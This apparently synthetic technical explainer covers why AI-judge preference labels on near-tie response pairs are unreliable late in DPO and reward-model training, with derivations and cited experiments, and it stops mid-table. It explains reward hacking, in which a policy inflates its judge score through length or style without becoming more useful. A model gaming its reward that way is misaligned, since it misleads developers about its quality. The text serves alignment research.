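# Unreliable AI preference labels on near-tie response pairs late in preference training

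## How AI-labelled preference training works and what a near tie is

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. Developers collect two responses to the same prompt, ask a labeller which is better, and adjust the model to make responses like the preferred one more probable and responses like the other less probable. At first, the labellers were human. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors labelled responses, and they agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. An AI judge, which is a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two, can do the same job. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. In the paper's test, people compared summaries from a model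 trained on AI labels with summaries from one trained on human labels, and preferred each about half of the time.

When the two responses are about equally good but the procedure requires a winner, the judge still picks one, and training treats that response as better whether or not it is. Researchers disagree about how often this happens late in training, how much harm it does and what to do about it.

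### One round of training

The literature calls the model in training the policy, because it serves as a source of responses to prompts. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, describe a full loop, in which the policy also acts as its own judge:

1. The policy, a version of Llama 2 70B already trained on human-written examples, samples four responses to each prompt.
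2. The judge scores each response from 0 to 5. Because the scores vary from one attempt to the next, it does this three times and the procedure takes the average.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one. Together with the prompt they form a preference pair. If the two scores are equal, the pair goes in the bin.
4. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method explained below, updates the policy on these pairs.
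5. The updated policy samples new responses, and the loop starts again.

The first pass used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Repeated rounds of this kind are iterative preference training.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes a recent example of a single round with an outside judge and stricter rules. The policy again gave four responses per prompt. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored most of the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the developers paired the best with the worst. They kept a pair only if the top score was above 6, the two scores were at least 2 points apart, and neither response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. The 2-point minimum is a fairly severe rule about ties, while the earlier recipe's rule was very mild. About 155,000 pairs went into training the 8-billion-parameter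 model.

Some developers shorten the round to a single training step. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current policy produces two responses at every step and a judge immediately picks one. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses a variant with several candidates per prompt, from which a selection rule chooses the pairs that the judge will label. Developers sample new responses because old labels become outdated. As Lee and colleagues point out, a policy drifts away from the responses on which its reward signal was trained. The drawback is that each new batch of pairs comes from a policy that has already improved.

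*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) expresses all these schemes as one loss with an interchangeable labelling function, which takes two responses and returns 1 if the first wins and 0 if the second does. People, an outside judge or the policy itself can provide the labels. In this basic form, the function cannot label a pair as a tie.

### How a judge produces a label

The simplest method is a pairwise verdict. The judge reads the prompt and both responses and names the better one, or declares a tie if its instructions allow that. However, the order of the responses can decide the verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested this on pairs designed to be close. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed a judge both answers in each order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46%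 and Claude-v1 on 24%. These percentages are a poor guide to current judges, since the ones tested date from 2023, but developers still use the same remedy. They ask for the verdict in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins twice.

If the judge's answers differ between the two orders, researchers can count the pair as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did, or remove it. In a small DPO experiment, *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) kept only the 307 of 382 pairs on which the judge gave the same answer in both orders. This check catches only answers that change with the order. A judge that favours longer responses will pick the longer one in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues warn that high consistency need not mean high accuracy.

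Numerical scores avoid the problem of order, since the judge can grade each response alone. The difference between two scores is the judge margin, which developers use to estimate how far apart the responses are in quality. This estimate is coarse for close pairs. Zheng and colleagues note that grading answers singly may miss subtle differences, and on a whole-number scale many good responses will receive the same score. Lee and colleagues get a finer score from the same judge by averaging all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, if the judge assigns 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4.

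A judge can also give probabilities instead of a pairwise verdict. Lee and colleagues ask the judge to answer "1" or "2", record the probability of each answer, repeat the question with the responses in reverse order, and average each response's two probabilities. If the judge gives response A a 70% chance in one order and 50% in the other, the result is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. This is called a soft label, which gives the probability that each response is preferred instead of naming a winner. It carries more information than a verdict, but a judge that gives a probability of 60% is not necessarily right 60% of the time.

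### The Bradley-Terry model

Nearly all of these methods rest on one assumption about how preferences arise, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ on prompt $x$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r^*$ is the true quality of a response and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the quality gap, which nobody observes directly.

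With a gap of 0.2, the better response wins 55% of the time. With a gap of 2, it wins 88% of the time. So 45% of the labels on the close pairs and 12% of those on the distant pairs go to the worse response, and this is with a judge that has no leaning at all. Asking again helps least where help is most wanted. By the same arithmetic, a majority of three independent verdicts raises 88% to 96%, but 55% only to 57%. (The gap is in units of log odds, so 2 here has nothing to do with 2 points on a judge's scale of 1 to 10.)

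The model fits AI judges badly in two ways. First, it treats each label as a separate random draw, but *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that in typical datasets the response with the higher score always wins. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same question also repeats its mistakes, so the 55% can only describe the share of correct labels across many pairs with that gap, and whether it does has to be measured. Second, the model has no outcome for a tie, so one of two equally good responses must still win, each with a 50% chance. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) starts from this limitation.

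### The reward-model loss and the DPO loss

There are two main ways to train on the pairs. The older one first builds a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The chosen ("winning") response is $y_w$, the rejected ("losing") one is $y_l$, and $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to maximize the score minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for diverging from a reference model,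 which is usually the policy as it was before this training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. The policy that best solves the second stage has a known form, and turning that form around expresses the reward through the policy: it equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two responses to the same prompt that extra term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

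$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model. The policy margin $m_\theta$ is $\beta$ times how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the policy margin is $\beta \log 4$. That is 0.14 with the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Yuan and colleagues used, and 0.69 with the $\beta$ of 0.5 that the LLM-jp developers used.

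In both losses, the label only determines which response is called $y_w$. The formula treats a pair with a quality gap of 0.2 the same as a pair with a gap of 2. A wrong label swaps the two responses, so training favors the worse one.

### Four things called a tie

Papers on this subject use "tie", "close" and "similar" to mean at least four things: equal true quality, equal judge scores, nearly identical text, and a policy margin near zero.

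An invented example shows how these kinds of near tie differ. A visitor asks when the last ferry leaves an island, and the right answer is 17:40. Response A reads "The last ferry leaves at 17:40." Response B is the same sentence with 18:40 in it. Response C reads "Be on the pier by half past five, since the final crossing is at 17:40 and nothing runs after that until morning." A judge without a timetable gives A and B 7 points each, and gives C 9 because it sounds more helpful. A and B are tied in score and nearly identical in text, but B would make the visitor miss the ferry. A and C differ in score and text, but they are tied in true quality because this visitor wanted only the time. The policy margin is zero for both pairs before DPO begins, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Training on C as the winner then widens the margin between C and A, even though C is no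 more useful to this visitor.

In real data, too, *Less is More* (2025) found a "notably weak" correlation between policy margins and the margins of an external reward model. For some pairs with a large positive policy margin, the reward model scored the other response much higher. Huang and colleagues show a mislabelled pair in which neither margin is near zero: the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the policy margin was −5.5, meaning that the policy favoured the correct answer.

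Responses with similar text are often similar in quality, but textual similarity is only a clue that a pair is nearly tied. *AIPO* (2024) reports that chosen and rejected responses resemble each other more when the policy has generated them itself, which makes them hard for a reward model to rank. The definition of a tie can also vary within one paper. Chen and colleagues picked their "tied pairs" for translation by the smallest difference in an automatic quality score, and for summarization by the smallest policy margin under a model they had already trained with DPO. A result about one kind of tie may not hold for another.

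The term near tie is best kept for the first sense, a pair whose two responses differ little in true quality, whatever their wording. This is the sense in which a label can be close to a coin toss. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so every method for handling near ties uses one of the other three senses.

### Noise, bias and reward hacking

Wrong labels are of two kinds, random label noise and judge bias. Random errors favour no particular kind of response and average out over many pairs. Experimenters can add them deliberately. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), for example, runs three rounds of DPO, has a reward model label the pairs, and flips a set share of the labels at random before each new round of training. Errors from judge bias lean the same way each time. The standard example, described in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), is a preference for the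 longer response when quality does not differ.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) models human labels as true quality plus noise with an average of zero, and AI labels as true quality plus a fixed bias that depends on the response. More data averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias. The mathematics is right, but the contrast between human and AI labels is too sharp. People are biased too, and an AI judge's scores can vary between runs, which is why Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores. The pattern of errors across the dataset matters more for training than how the judge produced them. For example, a judge that always favours the first response is systematically biased, but if the developer shuffles the order, its errors favour no kind of response and behave as random label noise.

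*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI labelling as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI judge does, and raises the question of how the judge's bias affects what the policy learns. Bias in the labels can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns during training to raise its score from a judge or reward model without improving the true quality of its responses, or while lowering it. For example, if the judge favours length, the policy's answers may grow longer and score higher without becoming more useful. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) adds that a hack tied to one particular answer stays within the training set, while a hack tied to a form of answer spreads beyond it.

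Proposals for dealing with near ties fall into five groups. The most common is to discard them, as Llama 3's developers did with pairs of similar responses. A second is to keep the pairs and record the doubt in the label, as a declared tie or a probability. A third is to accept the labels and correct the training loss for the errors they are likely to contain. A fourth, which opposes the first three, is to train on close pairs deliberately, on the view that the model has little left to learn from easy pairs late in training. The fifth traces the problem to the choice of which responses to compare, and would pair responses that differ more.

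## Do response pairs become closer as training goes on?

All five proposals assume that near ties become more common as the policy improves. Two round-by-round training records, one with human raters and one with an AI judge, support this but don't show that it always happens. If pairs become close because the prompts are too easy or the samples too alike, a developer can change the prompts or the sampling. But if the judge has stopped detecting differences that are still there, the pairs may not be near ties.

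### Two records over successive rounds

Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes 14 weekly batches of human comparisons, about 1.4 million in total. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and had to choose one. They then rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". As training went on, newer versions of the model supplied the responses. The share of pairs rated "negligibly better/unsure" rose "dramatically", while the share rated significantly better fell. The developers attribute this to improved models increasingly giving annotators two equally good responses.

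That category combines two situations, since an annotator may see no difference or may be unable to tell. The second could have become more common for a reason unrelated to quality, because the texts grew longer and longer texts are harder to compare. Between the first batch and the last, the average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens (word pieces), and the average example, including the preceding conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008. The ratings moved closer even though each pair came from two different variants of the model, sampled with varying amounts of randomness, which should have kept the responses different.

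The evidence from AI-labelled pairs is more recent. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of the self-rewarding loop on Llama-3.1-8B, pairing the answers that the model itself scored highest and lowest out of seven. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the chosen and rejected responses from every round, and the difference between their scores shrank about ninefold. Over the same rounds, the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that represent the two responses in a model's last layer rose. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

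Using one outside judge throughout was a sensible choice, because a change in the policy's own scoring habits could otherwise look like a change in its responses. But GPT-4o-mini only measured the pairs, and the policy selected them. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, the expected gap is

$$\text{gap} \approx 2.7\,\rho\,\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's scores across the seven responses to a prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the policy's scores and GPT-4o-mini's. The 2.7 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the highest and lowest of seven random draws. A ninefold fall could mean that $\sigma$ dropped to a ninth of its earlier value, or that $\sigma$ and $\rho$ each dropped to a third, in which case the responses became only three times closer and the policy became worse at ranking them. The rise in similarity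 fits either explanation, since two responses picked almost at random will usually be more alike than the best and the worst. So the ninefold figure may overstate how far the responses converged, and it comes from one policy, one judge and one set of prompts.

The two records also suggest different causes. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a strong reference model. Under ordinary self-rewarding, the Llama-3.1-8B policy won only about 20% of these comparisons, so it is very unlikely that its paired responses became close because both were excellent. Wang and colleagues attribute the closeness to a loss of variety, which earlier research had found in models after reinforcement learning. When they took the rejected responses from the initial model and some of the chosen ones from a further-trained version, the gap between chosen and rejected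 responses shrank much less.

### Closer pairs or unfamiliar pairs

Near ties are hard for reward models. Touvron and colleagues found that their helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs in which annotators rated one response significantly better, but on only 55% of those in which they rated it negligibly better or were unsure. Low accuracy on new data could therefore mean that the pairs have become closer, but it doesn't prove it.

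A later project at Meta shows why this can mislead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Human annotators compared responses either at the end of a finished conversation (static) or while chatting with the character themselves (interactive). The developers trained four reward models in late 2024, each on all the data collected up to its date, and tested each one on four batches. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with static data first and interactive second.

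| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

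On batches later than their training data, the reward models were right 56 to 62% of the time on static data and 50 to 55% on interactive data, where guessing would give 50%. Once the training data included a batch, accuracy on that batch rose to at least 72% for static data and 61% for interactive data. The last model's static accuracy was the same on the September and December batches, and its interactive accuracy was slightly higher on December. It should have done worse on December if those pairs had been much closer than the September ones.

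This points to a shift in the data. Each month brought different conversations and responses, and a reward model that had not seen them could not rank them well. Adding later batches also did little to improve accuracy on earlier ones. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences. The argument requires test pairs that were not in the training data, because a large model can memorize even random labels.

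Noise in the test labels also lowers the figures. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Before training on these pairs, a reward model agreed with one randomly chosen annotator 59% of the time, and with unanimous verdicts 67% of the time. Training on single labels raised agreement with one annotator by about 1 point and agreement with unanimous verdicts by about 4, so a test against single labels would have missed most of the improvement.

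So an accuracy of 55% could come from near ties, unfamiliar data or noisy test labels. Retraining on part of the new batch and testing on the rest helps distinguish the first two, since retraining should restore accuracy on unfamiliar pairs but not on true ties. The *CharacterFlywheel* results don't contradict the Llama 2 record. They cover only about three months, and the responses came from a pool of models or from prompting a model to rewrite an answer, which may have kept the pairs from becoming closer.

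### Prompt difficulty

For questions with a right answer, suppose the policy is correct with probability $p$ and a developer samples two independent responses. The chance that exactly one is right is $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p$ is 0.1, 50% when $p$ is 0.5, and 18% again when $p$ is 0.9. Otherwise both are right or both are wrong, so they tie on correctness. Ties therefore become less common as the policy improves from 10% to 50%, and become more common only once it gets more than half of the questions right.

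Response pairs tend to become closer when a policy trains repeatedly on the same prompts. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), four rounds on a fixed set of training problems raised accuracy on mathematical word problems from 55.6% to 81.6%. The successive gains were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points, and the paper links the decline to the fixed set of prompts. If every problem were equally hard, these accuracies would imply that the share of random pairs with exactly one right answer fell from 49% to 30%. The real share would be lower, because a policy always solves some problems and never solves others. The shrinking gains do not prove that ties caused the slowdown, but because an answer key can settle which response is right, the slowdown can be explained without an unreliable judge.

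Harder prompts can widen the quality gap between responses again. Llama 3's developers made their prompts more complex as the model improved after each round, but the Llama 2 results suggest that this isn't always enough. Touvron and colleagues had also asked Llama 2's annotators to start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones. The reward scores of sampled responses fell from batch to batch, which suggests that the prompts were getting harder, but the share of near ties still rose. Prompts can also be so hard that both responses fail completely, which leaves them as closely matched as two that both succeed.

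Nie and colleagues therefore look for prompts on which the responses differ. They first chose prompts with the lowest average reward score, but longer conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, and this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. They now sample several responses to each prompt and prioritize prompts whose scores vary most. This should widen judge margins but not necessarily quality gaps, because a reward model's scores can also vary with style.

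### Variety among the samples

How close two responses are depends on where they come from. A policy's own responses are more alike than responses from other sources, and *AIPO* found that the policy also assigns them much higher probabilities. Part of the increase in near ties may therefore happen suddenly, when a developer switches from a ready-made dataset to the policy's own samples, rather than gradually as the policy improves.

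The policy rarely repeats itself word for word. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which extends the self-rewarding loop, sampled seven responses per prompt, 35,000 per round, from a model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and typically found no more than 50 duplicates. But differently worded responses can still make the same points and mistakes.

Sampling more responses from the same policy widens the quality gap between the best and worst responses only slowly. If quality is normally distributed and the judge can identify them, the gap averages 1.1 standard deviations for two responses, 2.1 for four and 2.7 for seven. If the standard deviation halves, a developer who goes from four samples to seven still gets a narrower gap than before.

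A response from another model can add differences that the policy's own samples lack. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds, using new prompts in each round and adding a GPT-4o response to the policy's own. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. In separate tests, changing the number of the policy's own samples between one and seven moved the win rate by at most 2.1 points, while removing the GPT-4o responses lowered it by at least 6. This fits the idea that variety matters more than quantity. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-4o wrote the added responses, rated the candidates and judged the final test, so the policy may have gained partly by learning to sound like GPT-4o. Each result also comes from a single run.

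### A judge at its limit

The judge margin can shrink while the quality gap stays the same. One reason is that the scoring scale has a maximum. The rubric in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* awards up to five points, the last for a response that is "impeccably tailored" to the question. If a judge gives most responses a 4 or a 5, it has little room to separate good from better. A judge may also lack the knowledge to detect the remaining differences. For example, it may rate two long proofs as equally convincing because it can't find the error in one of them.

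The same paper argues that a policy's progress will soon level off if its judge does not improve, and its main comparison gives some support for this. Both versions of the loop started from the same model and used the same safeguard against responses growing longer. In the standard version, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo over four rounds was 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%. In the other version, the model also trained on comparisons of its own judgments during the first two rounds, to make it a better judge, and the win rates were 27.9%, 32.7%, 35.5% and 39.4%. The standard version gained 0.6 points in the last round, while the other gained 4.0.

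If the standard version stalled only because its policy's responses had become too similar, it is hard to explain why a policy at almost the same level after round three still had so much to learn. A better judge is a plausible explanation. But the larger gain came two rounds after judge training had stopped, and the two policies may have differed in ways that their win rates don't show.

A direct test would be to have a much stronger judge rescore pairs from a late round, or to use tasks whose answers a developer can check. If the stronger judge finds clear and correct differences, the first judge was too weak to detect them. If it finds none, the pairs are more likely to be near ties. The measurement by Wang and colleagues is a partial test, since GPT-4o-mini was independent of the policy that had selected the pairs. It found less and less difference between the responses, but a stronger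 judge might have found more.

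## What unreliable labels do to DPO and to reward models

Two responses may be close because both are good, or may only look close because the judge can't detect the difference. Either way, the judge's label tells the loss only which response won. An unreliable label can do almost no harm, or it can teach the policy something unrelated to quality, depending on how the loss turns one pair into a change in the model.

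### The gradient on one pair

Training changes the policy's parameters in small steps against the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. For one pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, and its derivative with respect to the policy margin is $-\sigma(-m_\theta)$. The reference model stays the same throughout, so the margin depends on the parameters only through the policy's own two log-probabilities. The chain rule then gives

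$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(-m_\theta)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}$$

A step in this direction makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The weight, between 0 and 1, scales the step.

At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero and every weight is 0.5, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. A pair whose label is close to random therefore gets the same weight as a pair with an obvious winner. DPO also has no separate reward model that a developer could check first. *PLC-DPO* (2026) says that a pair with a flipped label or no real winner becomes "a direct gradient on the policy".

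As the policy learns, wrongly labelled pairs come to have more weight than correctly labelled ones. Suppose the policy has learned from many pairs that careful answers beat careless ones, and its margin in favour of the careful answer has reached 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12. A wrongly labelled pair has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, about seven times as large. This weighting helps when labels are accurate, because it concentrates training on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, but inaccurate labels make it concentrate training on the judge's mistakes.

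### Where the pushes balance

The growing weight of wrong labels limits how far noisy data can move the policy. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels on some kind of pair is wrong, and let $m$ be the policy's margin in favour of the better response. Correct labels push $m$ up with a total strength of $(1-e)\,\sigma(-m)$, and wrong ones push it down with $e\,\sigma(m)$. The two are equal at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

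The expected loss is also lowest at this value, which is 2.2 if 10% of the labels are wrong, 0.85 if 30% are wrong, 0.2 if 45% are wrong, and zero if the labels are random. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the same result in a more general form, using the probability that the noisy label favours a given response instead of $1-e$.

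Under the Bradley-Terry model, a quality gap of 0.2 produces 55% correct labels. At that rate, DPO's expected loss is lowest at a margin of 0.2, which matches the quality gap. So if a judge's mistakes followed that model exactly, and the policy learned only averages over many pairs, near ties would do no lasting harm, because the policy would learn that the responses are close.

Extra random errors shrink the margins but keep their order. If a further 20% of labels flip at random, pairs with a gap of 2 settle at a margin of about 1, and pairs with a gap of 0.2 settle at 0.12. Judge bias makes margins settle at the wrong value. If long and short responses are equally good but the judge picks the longer one 70% of the time, the margin settles at 0.85 in favour of the longer response, and more data only makes it settle there more precisely.

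A small policy margin can involve a large change in behaviour because the margin includes the factor $\beta$. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a margin of 0.2 means that the policy's odds of giving the chosen response instead of the rejected one are 7.4 times the reference model's. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the same margin makes them 1.5 times the reference model's.

### One label per pair

The balance above requires many pairs that the model treats alike, some labeled correctly and some incorrectly. A real dataset usually has only one label for each pair, so no opposing label limits the margin on that pair, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A flexible model can therefore reduce its total loss by distinguishing individual pairs and raising the margin on each, whether or not the label is correct.

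*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for reward models trained on graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The models learn cut-off points that divide the range of score differences into grades. If a model places every training pair in its labelled grade, multiplying all its scores and cut-offs by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. The same argument applies to labels that only mark which response is better. It requires the model to match its training labels, whether or not those labels are correct, so it also covers a model that has memorized wrong labels. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large cut-offs to keep the scores and cut-offs finite.

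How much a model memorizes depends partly on how often it sees each pair. In their self-rewarding experiments, Wang and colleagues went through the pairs once per round, with a very low learning rate. In a single pass, each wrong label contributes to only one update. Afsharrad and colleagues trained their reward models for eight passes in the main experiments, which gives the models far more opportunity to memorize wrong labels.

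Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, go further and argue that ordinary training inevitably memorizes wrong labels. They write the expected loss on an example as the loss against the correct label plus the loss against wrong labels, each weighted by its probability. Because training has to reduce this sum, they conclude that it must fit the errors too. The split is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. If fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the sum is lowest when the model still favours the correct answer. Memorizing the errors also requires enough training and a model that can tell the examples apart.

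### Does the gradient vanish on close pairs?

Wang and colleagues, who measured the ninefold fall in score differences, expect a different failure. They argue that as the two responses become alike, the two halves of the direction cancel, the gradient vanishes and training collapses. Their theorem puts an upper limit on what remains:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\big\|h_w-h_l\big\|$$

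Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The proof treats the log-probability gradient as a smooth function of the representation, so between $h_w$ and $h_l$ the gradient can change by at most $C$ times the distance between them. $C$ is the function's steepest slope on the straight line from $h_w$ to $h_l$, which is finite and depends on the pair. If the distance goes to zero, so does the direction, and the weight can't offset this because it never exceeds 1.

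The proof idealizes language models in two ways. It assumes that two different responses can be arbitrarily close, although text is discrete. It also assumes that the mapping from text to representation stays fixed during training, although training changes the network that computes it. The basic idea still applies, because two paraphrases with much the same wording will push most parameters in opposite directions by similar amounts.

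The more serious limit is that the theorem concerns distance between representations, while a near tie concerns quality. In the ferry example, the short correct answer and the chattier one are equally useful to the visitor, but they share few words and their representations could be far apart. The theorem then allows a large gradient. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* analyses a simplified policy that makes it easier to see what that gradient changes. In this policy, a list of features describes each response, and the step on a pair is proportional to the difference between the two lists. Suppose one feature measures correctness and another friendliness. If two responses are equally correct but differ in friendliness, the step trains only friendliness.

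Whether such steps add up depends on the judge. If 10,000 pairs of equally good responses each produce a step of the same size towards or away from the friendlier style, and the labels are random with even odds, the surplus in one direction will typically be about 100 steps. If the judge picks the friendlier response 60% of the time, the surplus will be about 2,000 steps towards the friendlier style.

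Responses with nearly the same text can also differ greatly in quality. The answers with 17:40 and 18:40 are nearly identical, so most of their gradients cancel and the useful part of the update comes from one digit. The gradient does not generally vanish on near ties, because responses of equal quality can be worded differently, and bad labels on those pairs cause the damage. If the gradient did vanish, bad labels would waste computing time but do little damage.

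Training didn't fully collapse in the experiments either. Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of the Llama-3.1-8B policy rose from 13.3% to 17.0%, 17.5% and then 19.9%. Scores on two other benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, dipped slightly in the last round, so progress may have been running out. But Wang and colleagues tracked the similarity of the responses and their score differences, not the size of the gradient. A smaller gradient also doesn't always mean smaller steps, because Adam, a very common optimizer, divides each step by a running average of the gradient's recent size, which largely cancels a uniform reduction in the gradient.

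At the start of a round, the policy margin is zero for every pair, close or not, which gives each pair a weight of 0.5. A large positive margin makes the weight small. This conflicts with the paper's other argument, that the signal weakens when both responses come from the current model because the margin approaches zero.

### Reward models

The gradient of the reward-model loss has the same form as DPO's, except that the difference between the two responses' scores replaces the policy margin, and the gradients of the scores replace the log-probability gradients. Much of the analysis therefore applies to reward models too, but the consequences differ because the policy will later train on the scores.

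If the labels on true ties are random, they carry no information about quality, so what a reward model learns by fitting them won't help it score new responses. If the model can't fit them individually, they pull its score differences towards zero, as random errors do in DPO. Smaller differences weaken the second stage of training, because the penalty for diverging from the reference model becomes larger relative to the reward. If noise halves every difference, the effect on the best policy is the same as doubling $\beta$, and a developer could undo it by halving $\beta$. If noise shrinks some differences more than others, the effect is harder to repair, because the same $\beta$ applies to every kind of response.

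Overconfidence is the opposite problem. Afsharrad and colleagues trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset with seven grades of preference. One was trained only on which response won, the other also on the grades. On RewardBench, a test set of response pairs, the first model ranked 433 pairs wrongly. In those pairs it gave the worse response an average lead of 3.8 and a lead of up to 20, which is near certainty on the logistic scale. The second model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average lead of 0.5 and none above 2.5. The drop in the number of errors is easier to interpret than the drop in their size, because the second model's training included the penalty on cut-offs, which tends to keep all its scores small. A fair comparison of size would also need the leads on pairs that each model ranked correctly.

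Biased labels on near ties teach a reward model the judge's bias, which is worse than just wasting capacity. If the judge prefers the longer response in 70% of true ties, a reward model that ignores length has an average loss of 0.69 on these pairs. One that scores the longer response 0.85 higher has a loss of 0.61. Knowledge about quality can't reduce the loss because the responses are equally good, so the model can only learn a surface cue. Clear pairs in which a shorter response wins reduce this length bonus, so its size depends on the mix of pairs. If near ties make up a growing share of the data, the bonus should grow too.

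Pan and colleagues describe much the same danger, in which AI judges favour wordy but incorrect answers and the policy later amplifies the error. Their experiments do not test this, because they flip labels at set rates regardless of the response's length or style.

### Tests with added noise

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how much label corruption a reward model can tolerate. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, whose grades run from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), and corrupted a share of the training labels in one of two ways. "Random" noise replaced a label with any of the seven grades, each equally likely. The noise they call a "systematic shift" moved a label up or down one grade with equal probability. The table gives percent accuracy on two sets of clean test pairs, where guessing would give about 50%.

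| Share of labels changed | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, random | RewardBench, one grade | RM-Bench, one grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
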